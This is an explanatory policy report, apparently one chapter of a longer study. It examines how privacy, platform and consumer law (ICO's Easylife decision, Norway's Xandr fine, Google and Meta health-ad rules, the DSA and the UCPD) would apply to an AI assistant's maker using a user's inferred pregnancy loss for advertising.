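None of the 145,400 people complained to the ICO about the profiling. Easylife never told customers that it had drawn conclusions from their orders, so they would not have known to complain, and the lack of complaints is not evidence that they didn't mind. The ICO calls such profiling "invisible" processing, meaning that a company uses people's data for a purpose they are unaware of.

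Easylife's callers nearly revealed the profiling by mentioning the order and arthritis in the same question, yet nobody complained about it. Some customers may have taken the question for friendly interest. Easylife told the ICO that its elderly customers were "often glad to talk to someone about their medical conditions", which is also true of many people who use AI assistants. A hotel advert on Thursday gives the woman far less evidence of profiling, because it doesn't mention Monday's scan.

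The ICO discovered the profiling by accident. Its search for marketing that exploited the Covid-19 pandemic led it to a company that promoted funeral plans by telephone. That led it to Easylife's unwanted calls, and then to the trigger products.

The ICO's reasoning on harm is less developed than its reasoning on Article 9. It said the profiling had caused distress and might have caused financial damage, but that it couldn't quantify the damage because the processing was invisible. Its evidence of distress came from 25 complaints in a separate case, for which Easylife paid another £130,000. That case concerned more than 1.3 million calls to people who had registered not to receive them. One complainant was elderly, had impaired hearing and couldn't follow most of the call. Another needed a relative's help to get a refund for two mis-sold subscriptions.

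The ICO's stronger point was that the calls were intrusive in themselves, because they were based on conclusions about people's health that nobody had told them about. That argument doesn't require evidence of distress, so a regulator could use it against an assistant even if no user had noticed anything.

### Where an assistant differs from a catalogue

A conversation usually reveals much more about health than a purchase does. Buying a jar opener is weak evidence of arthritis, but the woman's questions about bleeding and the pram leave little doubt about her pregnancy loss. Easylife could say that its database looked like any other shop's. The "not stored" defence is weaker for an assistant that keeps its chats, because the stored chat itself reveals the loss.

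The assistant's maker has a better justification for making the inference than Easylife had. Easylife could sell a customer a jar opener without knowing anything about her joints, but someone who asks an assistant how long bleeding lasts wants an answer that fits her situation and would expect it to consider her health when replying. She wouldn't expect it to use the same inference to choose her hotel, so the ICO's objection that customers could not reasonably have expected the profiling applies to the hotel choice but not to a gentler tone.

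The telephone script was also convenient evidence, because the ICO could read the list of products alongside the question about arthritis and see what Easylife was trying to do. A language model writes a new reply each time, and its maker may never write down that a pram and a scan should lead it to recommend a retreat. An investigator would have to examine the model's instructions, the labels sent to the advert system and the records of what the system recommended. The investigator could also run hundreds of paired chats, with and without the pregnancy loss, and compare the results.

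Easylife chose its trigger products deliberately, so the decision against it doesn't settle what happens when a system learns such a pattern from clicks alone.

### A fine that shrank by four-fifths

The ICO started with a fine of £750,000 and raised it to £850,000, mainly because of the missing safeguards. It then added £500,000, bringing the total to £1.35 million, because it thought the lower sum would not deter a company with a turnover of £51.6 million in 2020. It did not separately deduct profits, although Easylife had disclosed what it earned from the campaign.

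Easylife appealed. In March 2023 the two sides agreed on a fine of £250,000, and a judge approved the deal without a hearing. The First-tier Tribunal's order, *Easylife Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2023), replaced the notice with one "in identical terms" except for the amount. The ICO (2023) announced that Easylife accepted its findings.

The public explanation for the cut is brief. According to Ropes & Gray's *ICO agrees to reduce Easylife's monetary penalty*, the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said that Easylife had stopped the unlawful processing. But Easylife had already told the ICO this before the original fine, so it hardly explains a £1.1 million reduction. The final penalty was about £1.72 per person profiled.

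The case has little formal weight as a precedent. The ICO describes Upper Tribunal decisions as binding case law, but Easylife's appeal ended one level below, and no judge ruled on whether a guess from a purchase is health data. Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy supplier, fought its fine as far as the Court of Appeal. JD Supra's *English Court reviews the ICO's first GDPR fine (again)* reports that the court confirmed a reduced penalty of £92,000 in December 2024, but that case concerned patient documents in unlocked crates, not inferences.

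The Easylife case is better evidence of what the ICO will do than of what a court would decide. The ICO has kept the same position in its guidance since, and a company that ignored that position could expect an investigation, but also room to negotiate.

### Norway's record fine over Grindr data

A larger case about sensitive data in advertising followed in October 2026, when Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the advertising company Xandr 92 million kroner over data from the dating app Grindr. Microsoft had bought Xandr in 2022. Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, called the penalty a record and reported that Xandr had three weeks to appeal. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reported that the decision, dated 2 October, gave the sum as about €8.5 million, while the authority's press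 release gave €8.6 million.

The case concerned real-time bidding, in which an app offers advertisers a space on someone's screen while the page loads, and sends them information about that person to help them decide what to bid. Xandr worked for both the apps selling space and the advertisers buying it. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000* (2026) lists the data Xandr handled as an advertising ID, an IP address and the fact that the person was using Grindr. Datatilsynet held that this fact alone was data concerning sexual orientation, because Grindr is aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. It found breaches of Article 6(1) and Article 9(1) of the GDPR.

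Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. Datatilsynet rejected this and treated Xandr as a joint controller, meaning a company that shares legal responsibility for the processing. It held that each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use. The consent Grindr had collected was not valid. Rijo also reports that Xandr deleted records of the processing while it knew it was under investigation.

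This matters for use 4. Suppose an assistant's maker sends an advertising partner the woman's advertising ID and the fact that she has been using a pregnancy-loss support feature. On Datatilsynet's reasoning, the partner would hold special category data even though it received no chat or diagnosis, and it couldn't rely on the maker's word alone that she had consented.

Datatilsynet had fined Grindr itself 65 million kroner for sharing the data. The law firm CMS reports that a district court and then the Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld the fine, with no further appeal. The Norwegian cases therefore have firmer legal support than Easylife's settlement, although they concern sexual orientation rather than health.

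They also began differently. The Norwegian Consumer Council commissioned a security firm to test what apps were sending to advertisers, and used the results in its complaint. The council's digital policy director said that none of Grindr's users would even have known that Xandr existed (quoted in Kaldestad, 2026, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint*). Even with the test results, the fine came almost seven years after the complaint.

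### What the two cases cover

The ICO's reasoning in Easylife covers all five uses when a company deliberately acts on an inferred pregnancy loss. It fits Thursday's advert and the recommendation inside an answer (uses 2 and 3) most closely. Under the Xandr decision, the recipient in use 4 is responsible too. Neither case helps much if the company acts only on a low mood. A test like the Consumer Council's could catch an assistant's app sending data straight from a phone to an advertiser, but not a transfer between two companies' servers. A regulator would have to demand the records of that transfer before anyone deleted them.

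## Google's and Meta's bans on health targeting, and the baby adverts that continued

Google and Meta can stop an advert before it runs, without waiting for a regulator. Both restrict how advertisers may use health information and have tightened or clarified their rules since 2022. But women who had lost a pregnancy were still complaining about baby adverts on Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2026.

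People can still see baby adverts under these rules because three separate steps determine who sees an advert. The advertiser selects an audience, such as women under 40 who are interested in yoga. It may also send the platform data about its customers, such as an email list or a record of who put a pram in an online basket. The platform's delivery system then predicts who will respond and shows them the advert. The health rules mostly govern audience selection and data sharing, and only indirectly limit what the delivery system may learn.

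### What Google forbids

Health is one of Google's "sensitive interest categories". According to Google's *Health in personalized advertising*, the category includes physical and mental health conditions, invasive procedures, disabilities and problems with intimate parts of the body. Google's examples include counselling for depression and "treatments for pregnancy and infertility". PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories*, a trade report from June 2026, reports 21 sensitive categories, including birth control, relationship hardships, and abuse and trauma.

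A company advertising something in these categories can't upload a customer list, target people who have visited its website, or ask Google to find more people like them. It can still use audiences that Google has built, such as people who seem to be shopping for a type of product or going through a "life event". Google's *Restricted targeting in personalised advertising* explains that Google builds its own audiences without sensitive signals, whereas an advertiser's list might contain them by accident. For instance, a fertility clinic's patient list identifies people with fertility problems even if the file's name doesn't mention fertility.

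Google makes that promise about its audiences but not about how its systems predict which people within an audience will click.

The restriction also depends on what the advert promotes, not on why the advertiser chose a particular person. A clinic offering counselling after a miscarriage falls within the health category, but a hotel doesn't. A hotel that obtained a list of recently bereaved women could upload it, and its advert for a quiet weekend would look unremarkable to a reviewer, who can check the advert much more easily than the hotel's reasons for choosing those women. That would go against the purpose of the policy, which Google's *Update to the Personalized advertising policy (May 2025)* (2025) describes as "prohibiting targeting users based on sensitive health conditions". A version from March 2025 also included a principle that adverts shouldn't exploit people's "difficulties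 or struggles".

The health restriction does not seem to cover a pram maker either, because prams and baby clothes aren't treatments. The company could show adverts to everyone who looked at prams on its website last month, including a woman who has since miscarried.

### The interests Meta removed and the proxies it left

Meta lets advertisers select people by interest from a long list of topics. *Updating Meta’s Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021), a notice to developers, announced that the company would remove topics "people may perceive as sensitive", including those about health, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The health examples were "Lung cancer awareness", "World Diabetes Day" and "Chemotherapy". Most existing campaigns could keep using the old topics until 17 March 2022.

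For The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022), reporters listed potentially sensitive topics before the change, and the alternatives Facebook's own tools suggested for them. They used Facebook's audience size estimates to calculate how far the groups overlapped, then searched for every topic again at the end of January 2022. Facebook had removed "BET", the name of a television channel aimed at Black viewers, but still offered "BET Hip Hop Awards", whose audience overlapped with it by 99%.

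For health topics, the reporters gave examples but no overlap figures. Facebook had removed "Diabetes mellitus awareness" and "Autism Awareness" but kept "Sugar substitute" and "Epidemiology of autism". The medical device company Medtronic was using "Sugar substitute" to advertise an insulin pen. It evidently thought the topic was worth paying for, although it is a weaker proxy than a named disease because many people without diabetes avoid sugar.

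A recruiter for medical studies of gay and bisexual men told The Markup that he had switched from targeting "LGBT culture" to targeting topics such as "RuPaul's Drag Race", and recruitment had stayed steady. He thought the change had made his work more complicated without achieving anything. His case also shows that a proxy can serve a purpose many people would approve of.

These findings are more than four years old, and Meta's targeting options have changed since. Meta removed several of the proxies after the reporters asked about them, and Medtronic said it had stopped using "Sugar substitute". *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) reports that Meta removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. Meta also introduced Advantage+ audiences, a tool that finds likely customers from people's past purchases, browsing and responses to adverts. Advertisers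 who use it don't have to select an interest, so they have less need for a proxy.

### What advertisers and apps send

Many shops put Meta's tracking code on their websites, which sends Meta data when a visitor views or buys a product. In November 2024, Meta emailed advertisers to warn that it would restrict this data collection for certain kinds of website from January 2025. Digiday reported that some health and wellness brands would no longer be able to use data on purchases and similar actions.

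Search Engine Land's *How to prevent Meta Ads restrictions on health and wellness campaigns* describes three levels of restriction. The level called "core setup" stops an advertiser from sending Meta custom labels or parts of web addresses. An address ending in "miscarriage-support", for example, would reveal a health fact by itself. A stricter level stops the advertiser from asking Meta to find people likely to take steps close to a purchase, such as adding something to a basket.

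In September 2025 Meta began blocking customer lists that suggest a health condition. The notice in GoHighLevel Assist's *Meta* uses "arthritis" and "diabetes" as examples. The restriction also covers lookalike audiences, which are people who resemble those on a list, according to Accelerated Digital Media's *Meta Continues to Place New Restrictions on Health Advertising*. A list called "arthritis customers" is easy to flag, but Easylife's list of people who had bought jar openers might have passed because nothing in it mentioned a disease.

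The clearest recent evidence of data about a pregnancy loss reaching an advertising company comes from *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 Android apps for tracking periods, fertility or pregnancy. In October 2025 a researcher entered the same invented events, including a pregnancy loss, into each app that could record them, while software recorded what the app sent to advertising services. The team then searched 7,829 requests for anything that revealed more than that someone had the app installed.

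Five of the 20 apps sent data that showed roughly what the user was doing. Two of them, BabyCenter and What to Expect, sent more specific details, such as the stage of a pregnancy or a baby's age. After the researcher recorded a loss, BabyCenter sent a web address containing "grief-loss". What to Expect, which had more than five million installs, sent Google's advertising service two fields that together revealed the loss and its approximate date.

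The leak from What to Expect seems to have been accidental. One field normally gave the user's stage, such as trying to conceive, pregnant or caring for a baby. The app left this field blank after the loss, and the researchers think the developers may have done this to avoid disclosing it. But the field was blank in no other test session, so a blank could indicate a loss. A second field still contained the number 17, the week the pregnancy ended.

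Jo and colleagues did not test whether anyone used the data to choose adverts. They may also have missed some leaks, because they looked for readable words and couldn't run several popular apps, including Flo and Clue. Still, many apps carried adverts without any leak that the team could find, so a pregnancy app can earn money from advertising without sending such details. The Google and Meta policies described above apply to companies that buy advertising, but these apps were selling advertising space.

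### How delivery finds people nobody asked for

Even when advertisers have fewer targeting options and share less data, the platform has to decide who sees each advert. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes how Meta does this. Whenever a user could be shown an advert, Meta holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. The advert with the highest total value wins. This value combines the advertiser's bid with a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy.

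A pram maker can therefore reach pregnant women without selecting them as an audience and without anyone labelling them "pregnant". It can make all adults eligible to see its adverts and tell Meta that it wants sales. Meta's system will then favour people who resemble earlier buyers, using what *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) summarises as a person's likes, friends and interests.

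Researchers have measured this kind of sorting mainly for race and gender. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reviews earlier audits, which found that Meta's delivery of housing and job adverts was skewed even when the advertiser had chosen a demographically balanced audience. There is much less direct evidence about health, because auditors can assemble a test audience by race or gender but can't easily assemble one of women who have recently miscarried.

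Since those audits, Meta has introduced a Variance Reduction System for housing adverts, following a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. It later extended the system to employment and credit adverts. The system adjusts bids to reduce differences between the people who are eligible for an advert and those who see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that it reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached. Meta can therefore correct its ad delivery when a government insists, but the correction does not extend to health or pregnancy.

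*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) found that deceptive, prohibited, clickbait or sensitive adverts made up a median of 10% of what its participants saw, and some participants saw them more than three times as often. Advertisers had targeted many of the sensitive adverts narrowly, but had made every adult in the United States eligible to see some of the problematic ones. The predictions Meta uses to deliver adverts are therefore a likely reason that certain people saw these broadly targeted adverts.

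### Gillian Brockell's letter

In 2018 Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in the womb. *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*, from Tommy's, quotes a letter in which she describes using hashtags such as #babybump on Instagram and clicking on adverts for maternity wear. She still saw maternity adverts when she returned to social media after the stillbirth.

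She tried to stop them by clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and giving the reason "It's not relevant to me". The adverts then changed to nursing bras, pushchairs and advice on getting a baby to sleep. In BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, she said, "I was trying to teach it that I wasn't pregnant anymore", but the ad system seemed to have inferred that she had given birth. The credit company Experian also emailed her an invitation to finish registering her child for credit tracking.

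Brockell published an open letter to the companies in December 2018. Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologised and pointed her to a setting that hid adverts about parenting. According to the BBC's *Bereaved mother criticises Facebook over baby ads*, Brockell used the setting and then saw an advert suggesting that she consider adoption. A month earlier, an English mother had written to Facebook because she still saw baby adverts after hiding adverts about parenting, babies, family and the home. Facebook blamed a bug, which it said it had fixed.

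Brockell's experience was common. *A picture-perfect pregnancy?* reports a poll of 1,116 women that the British baby-loss charity Tommy's published in July 2018. Targeted pregnancy adverts had upset 57% of them, and over 66% felt "bombarded" by pregnancy news and stories. The poll measured distress, so it doesn't show how many adverts the women saw or why they saw them. It also found that 84% felt there was an online community for people who had lost a baby, which helps explain why many don't leave social media.

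### Seven years later

In October 2025 the BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* reported similar cases. Sammi Claxon, who had five miscarriages, left social media to protect her mental health. After Rhiannon Lawson's son Hudson was stillborn at 22 weeks, she and her partner kept seeing adverts for prams and newborn essentials. Hayley Dawe, who lost twins after three unsuccessful rounds of IVF, filmed four pregnancy adverts appearing in her Facebook feed in just over 20 seconds.

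Dawe looked for pregnancy among the advert topics that Facebook lets users hide. She found topics such as wrestling, chocolate and board games, but not pregnancy. She marked some adverts as spam but was still seeing pregnancy promotions three weeks later. Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Meta, told the BBC that the spam button "was not connected to anything". He left in 2021, so he can't say how the button works now.

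Meta replied that its systems "aren't perfect and some ads may occasionally appear inconsiderate or out of place", and encouraged people to opt out of certain categories.

On 26 May 2026, Michelle Welsh, a Labour MP and the government's new maternity adviser, wrote to Meta asking it to meet bereaved families and make it easier for users to stop baby adverts, Compton reported for the BBC in *Meta baby ads are like 'a cot in your front room'*. The charities Sands, Petals and Tommy's signed the letter, as did the Royal College of Midwives and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Meta responded with the statement it had given the BBC in October. Facebook still had no separate topic for pregnancy, only one for parenting.

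Kathryn Lee, who lost twins in 2024, had already petitioned for better controls and gathered about 400 signatures. Her petition appears to be the UK Parliament petition *Require social platforms let users change algorithms after baby loss/miscarriage*, which closed with 389 signatures, short of the 10,000 that would have required the government to reply.

### A test of the "See less" setting

Castleman and Korolova tested whether Facebook's parenting setting works. In early 2024 they recruited 201 Facebook users, including 110 with a child under ten at home for the parenting part of the study. They randomly assigned half of the participants to mark "See less" for their topic, and collected adverts from everyone in three rounds about a week apart. They scored 3,868 adverts, counting a partly related advert as half.

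Among people who marked "See less" for parenting, the average share of related adverts fell from 16.3% to 13.9%, while in the comparison group it rose from 13.0% to 19.1%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Among people who used the setting, the share rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. That difference was significant only at the study's lenient threshold.

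The test was too small to prove that the setting does nothing, because each participant supplied at most 22 adverts. The researchers also asked people who had seen no related adverts to visit websites selling baby products or childcare, which gave Meta new reasons to show them some. All the parents had young children, and nobody has run the same experiment with bereaved women.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the setting was built for an older system. Facebook promised that after someone marked a topic, advertisers couldn't target them by an interest in it. But a delivery system that predicts who will buy nappies can reach those people without advertisers selecting that interest, so blocking the option may change little.

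### Stopping the adverts without learning of the loss

Brockell thought that companies that could detect her pregnancy should also have been able to detect her son's death. Her letter listed the clues, including three days of silence, the word "stillborn" and 200 teardrop emoticons from friends. In *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, Golpayegani (2021) makes a similar complaint about systems that detect a pregnancy from a few searches, yet keep showing baby adverts to women who search for symptoms of a loss or join support groups.

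Those clues are no harder for a computer to process than a hashtag, but acting on them means inferring the loss, which is at least as private as the pregnancy. As the discussion of Article 9 explained, that inference needs its own legal basis even when its purpose is protective.

The What to Expect leak shows another drawback of removing a woman from an audience of expectant mothers. If a company drops her in week 17, anyone who can compare the audience before and after may guess that her pregnancy has ended.

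Not inferring Brockell's pregnancy at all would have prevented the maternity adverts as well as those for nursing bras. To do this, Meta would probably have to stop personalising adverts for baby products altogether, since its ad delivery works without a "pregnant" label. Pram makers would pay more for each sale and some pregnant women would miss adverts they might have liked, but these drawbacks seem modest.

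A less drastic change would be to stop all pregnancy and baby adverts when a user marks one "not relevant", as Brockell did. The system would not need to work out whether she had miscarried, given birth or been shopping for a friend, and if it stopped the adverts by mistake, the user would only see fewer adverts for prams.

Google already offers a setting like the one suggested earlier for assistants. In April 2022, it added parenting and pregnancy to the sensitive advert categories that users can limit, initially for adverts on YouTube and other websites, according to Engadget's *Google will allow users to limit ads about parenting, weight loss*. Signed-in users can now limit "Pregnancy and parenting" adverts on Search, YouTube and Discover, although Google warns that a search can still bring up related adverts. The adverts are on by default, so a bereaved woman has to find the setting herself.

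A woman who has lost a pregnancy also has to deal with every other company that has her details. The Miscarriage Association's *Targeted advertising and how to stop it* recommends a checklist that covers clearing cookies and changing advert settings. It warns that readers will usually have to unsubscribe from emails one by one, and the charity suggests asking a relative or friend to do it if it feels too difficult.

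### Tanya O'Carroll's right to object

In 2017, Facebook showed Tanya O'Carroll baby adverts before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. She later sued Meta using the right to object to direct marketing, which gave her a legal way to stop the adverts without proving that Meta held health data.

This right comes from Article 21 of the GDPR, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. People can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company can't refuse on the grounds that its own interests matter more. It must stop using their data for that purpose, including for any related profiling. UK law defines direct marketing as advertising or marketing material directed to particular individuals, so the dispute was about whether Facebook's adverts met that definition.

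Meta argued that its adverts did not target individuals, because advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people. The BBC reported that the ICO disagreed. The 100-person minimum limits only the audience an advertiser can select. The auction then compares adverts for one user at a time, using predictions about that user, so the final choice is still individual.

The two sides settled in March 2025, and Meta agreed to stop using O'Carroll's personal data to target adverts at her. The agreement applies only to her. Because the case ended without a judgment, no court has ruled on the argument about groups of 100. As far as she and her lawyers knew in October 2025, she was the only one of more than 50 million Facebook users in the UK without personalised adverts.

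By then, more than 10,000 other people had lodged objections with Meta, according to O'Carroll. Open Rights Group's *Tell Meta no to stalker ads* accuses the company of still denying people this right, and asks supporters to urge their MPs to sign an Early Day Motion, a formal statement that rarely leads to a debate. In September 2025 Meta announced an advert-free subscription for British users, which the BBC reported would cost £2.99 a month. Lawson and Dawe both objected to paying to avoid adverts that hurt them.

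Unlike a pregnancy-loss filter, an objection would not require the woman in the example to tell the company what had happened. It would also cover adverts based on her low mood, which Article 9 may not protect. But she would have to act first, and the objection would not stop adverts that the company shows to everybody.

### When the rules catch a pregnancy pillow

Some companies that sell to pregnant women complain that Meta's health rules are too strict. In The Independent's *‘They made us feel like pregnancy was a bad word’*, BellaMoon, a small Irish brand, said Meta had reclassified its pregnancy pillow as a medical product in January 2025. BellaMoon removed "pregnancy" from its adverts and web addresses and renamed the product a "3-in-1 pillow", but Meta kept rejecting its requests for a review. BellaMoon said that over ten months it spent more than £100,000 on adverts that did not reach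 relevant people, and the share of its web traffic from Meta adverts fell from 70% to 20%.

Hertility, which sells home hormone and fertility tests, reported a 40% drop in traffic after a similar reclassification. Its co-founder said adverts for sperm tests and men's testosterone tests continued to run. These reports come from the companies themselves and don't show how Meta treats men's and women's products overall. But if Meta did leave comparable men's products unrestricted, the privacy rule would not explain the difference.

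Meta told The Independent that its measures "did not block these organisations from running ads" and only limited the data they could share. Both accounts may be partly right. If Meta no longer learns who bought a pillow, the advert can still run, but the delivery system has less data for finding the next buyer. The lost sales would then suggest that the 2025 restrictions weaken delivery for the businesses they cover. Meta can still learn from what people click on within Facebook and Instagram.

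Meta's treatment of ordinary posts is also disputed. In *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Pinsof and York (2026) say that Meta can remove content or restrict an account merely because someone discusses abortion care or their own medical experiences. These decisions fall under different rules from those for adverts, but they can also affect women looking for support after a miscarriage.

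Meta restricted a pillow seller because of its product, while bereaved women kept seeing adverts for prams. A rule based on product categories will produce both results unless it also covers baby products, because a pram isn't a health product and the rule doesn't depend on who sees the advert.

### Which of the five uses the platforms' rules cover

Google's and Meta's rules for advertisers, if applied to an assistant, would mainly restrict audience lists and shared data (use 4), and part of use 2. A clinic couldn't use its own list to reach the woman on Thursday, but the rules would do little to stop the assistant's own delivery system from choosing a spa hotel for her. They don't prevent a contextual advert on Monday (use 1) or address a recommendation in the assistant's own voice (use 3) or a price timed to her mood (use 5). Outsiders can check the targeting options offered to advertisers,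 as The Markup did, or record what an app sends from a phone. To detect what a delivery system has learned, they need many volunteers or test accounts, and even a study with 201 participants left the effect of one setting uncertain.

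## European bans on particular uses: adverts from health profiles and selling that exploits misfortune

Google's and Meta's health rules are company policies, which the companies can change. European law bans some kinds of advertising and selling even if the woman in the example has agreed to the use of her data. These bans are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries; the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which covers selling to consumers in general; and the AI Act. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the UCPD and close some of the gaps in these laws.

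### An advert ban that consent cannot lift

Article 26(3) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bans online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and the list of special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, but does not include Article 9's exceptions.

Explicit consent does not lift the ban on adverts based on health profiles. According to the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, the ban applies even if a platform has a valid legal basis and meets an Article 9 exception. Pinsent Masons read the 2025 draft the same way in *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*.

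Under the ban, a woman who would welcome adverts for bereavement retreats can't opt in to them on a platform, although she can still search for a retreat herself. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether her consent was valid.

The ban refers to Article 9, so the Court of Justice's broad reading of health data should apply to it. A platform would break the rule if it chose Thursday's spa hotel advert using a label such as "rest and recovery" derived from Monday's chat. Choosing the advert because she seemed sad probably wouldn't break the rule, since a passing mood isn't special category data. The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains a similar ban with the same weakness. Meineck (2026) complains in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are rich or poor, or think of themselves as losers.

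Platforms have not always complied. The research organisation AI Forensics examined the public repository of adverts that the DSA requires X to keep. The CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) reports that major brands, public institutions and financial institutions had targeted adverts using what appeared to be special category data, including health conditions. Nine organisations filed a formal complaint with the EU and national authorities, according to Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation*. Outsiders could find this targeting because the repository recorded it. A pattern learned by the platform's own delivery system would be much harder to find there.

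### Why ChatGPT may fall outside the ban

An assistant's maker may not need to argue about profiling, because Article 26(3) covers only online platforms. An online platform, as defined in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, is a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and also disseminates it to the public, as Facebook does with posts. An assistant stores the woman's chats but doesn't show them to anyone else.

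On 31 August 2026, the Commission put ChatGPT in a different category by designating it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This tier covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of ChatGPT search users there at 159.1 million. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many chats never involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

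From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to users' mental well-being and fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover its advertising system. OpenAI will also have to publish an advert repository and give approved researchers access to data. But the DSA defines search engines separately from online platforms, and Article 26(3), which bans adverts based on health profiles, mentions only platforms. On a plain reading, the ban does not apply to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT is in the DSA's most closely supervised tier.

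The Commission could still object to such adverts as a risk that OpenAI had failed to reduce. That would take longer than enforcing a ban, and OpenAI would have more say over the remedy. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the DSA has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' measures against advertising harms work.

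The gap has little effect now because OpenAI doesn't personalise ChatGPT's adverts in the European Economic Area. But that is OpenAI's own decision, and a few weeks before the designation it announced that advertisers would be able to place adverts in ChatGPT across Europe.

Adverts on Facebook and Instagram are treated differently because both are online platforms. If Meta used a health conversation with Meta AI to choose an advert in someone's Instagram feed, Article 26(3) would apply, because it depends on who shows the advert, not on where the data came from. The woman's protection could therefore differ between two assistants even if she typed the same two questions into both.

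### Whether Monday's advert involves profiling

Even on a platform, the ban may not cover the clinic's advert beside Monday's reply (use 1), because the maker could call the advert contextual. Recital 68 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives this argument some support. It says that platforms should explain how they chose an advert, and it mentions contextual advertising, as an example of a method, separately from profiling.

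Using software to predict something about a person from a single message they wrote counts as profiling under the GDPR's definition, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The definition does not require a history of the person's behaviour.

The answer therefore depends on how the system chooses the advert. If it shows the clinic's advert beside every chat that contains the word "bleeding", it is matching words. If a language model connects the user's mentions of the scan and the pram, concludes that she has probably miscarried and requests a suitable advert, it has evaluated her health. Similarly, 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities described profiling as involving some assessment or judgement about a person. Interpreting the chat before choosing an advert is closer to profiling than to keyword matching, although the EU's courts have yet to settle the point.

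Article 26(3) is also limited to adverts, which the DSA defines as messages that a platform is paid to present. If the assistant recommends its maker's own paid plan, nobody has paid for the recommendation, so the ban doesn't apply.

### Selling to someone in a misfortune

The UCPD does apply to that recommendation, because it covers all traders, whether or not anyone has processed health data. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive, describes it as a "general safety net" and notes that it also binds traders outside the EU who target consumers there.

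The directive prohibits aggressive selling. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if, through harassment, coercion or undue influence, it is at least likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and to lead her to make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have made. Article 9 lists factors to consider, including, in point (c), the exploitation of a misfortune "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The trader must know of the misfortune and use it to influence her decision. For example, an undertaker might press a new widow to buy the most expensive coffin.

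Use 3 is less simple. Suppose the reply to Monday's question about bleeding ends by recommending a €15-a-month counselling app, and the app's developer pays the assistant's maker for each new subscriber.

A pregnancy loss is surely a grave enough misfortune, but it is less clear that the maker is aware of it. If employees wrote an instruction to offer counselling to users who seem bereaved, the company knows it is targeting them. If the model learned from sales data to recommend the app in such chats, the maker could say that no one at the company knew about this woman's loss. A court might respond that a company which lets software read and answer its customers' messages is responsible for what the software detects. That seems the better answer, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by automating its sales. The directive, written in 2005, doesn't address the point.

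A regulator would then have to show that the maker exploited the loss. The same app recommendation could be helpful advice or exploitation. Evidence of exploitation might include that the maker was paid for the recommendation, that the assistant left out free support from charities, or that it tended to recommend the app more often to people who seemed less able to compare prices.

Undue influence is probably the most difficult element. The directive defines it as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. In *Orange Polska* (C-628/17, 2019), the Court of Justice considered a telephone company that made customers sign their contracts while a courier waited at the door. It held that this was not aggressive in itself if customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive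 if the courier added pressure, for example by warning that a delay would mean a worse offer.

By that standard, one calm and clearly labelled suggestion of a counselling app is probably lawful. A regulator would have a stronger case if the assistant returned to the subject every evening, or suggested that women who don't get support take longer to conceive again. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, a trader who uses information about a consumer's vulnerabilities may be exercising undue influence, which would help the regulator. An assistant has some power over a user who relies on it to tell her whether her bleeding is normal. But the guidance isn't binding, and pressure in a friendly conversation is hard to identify.

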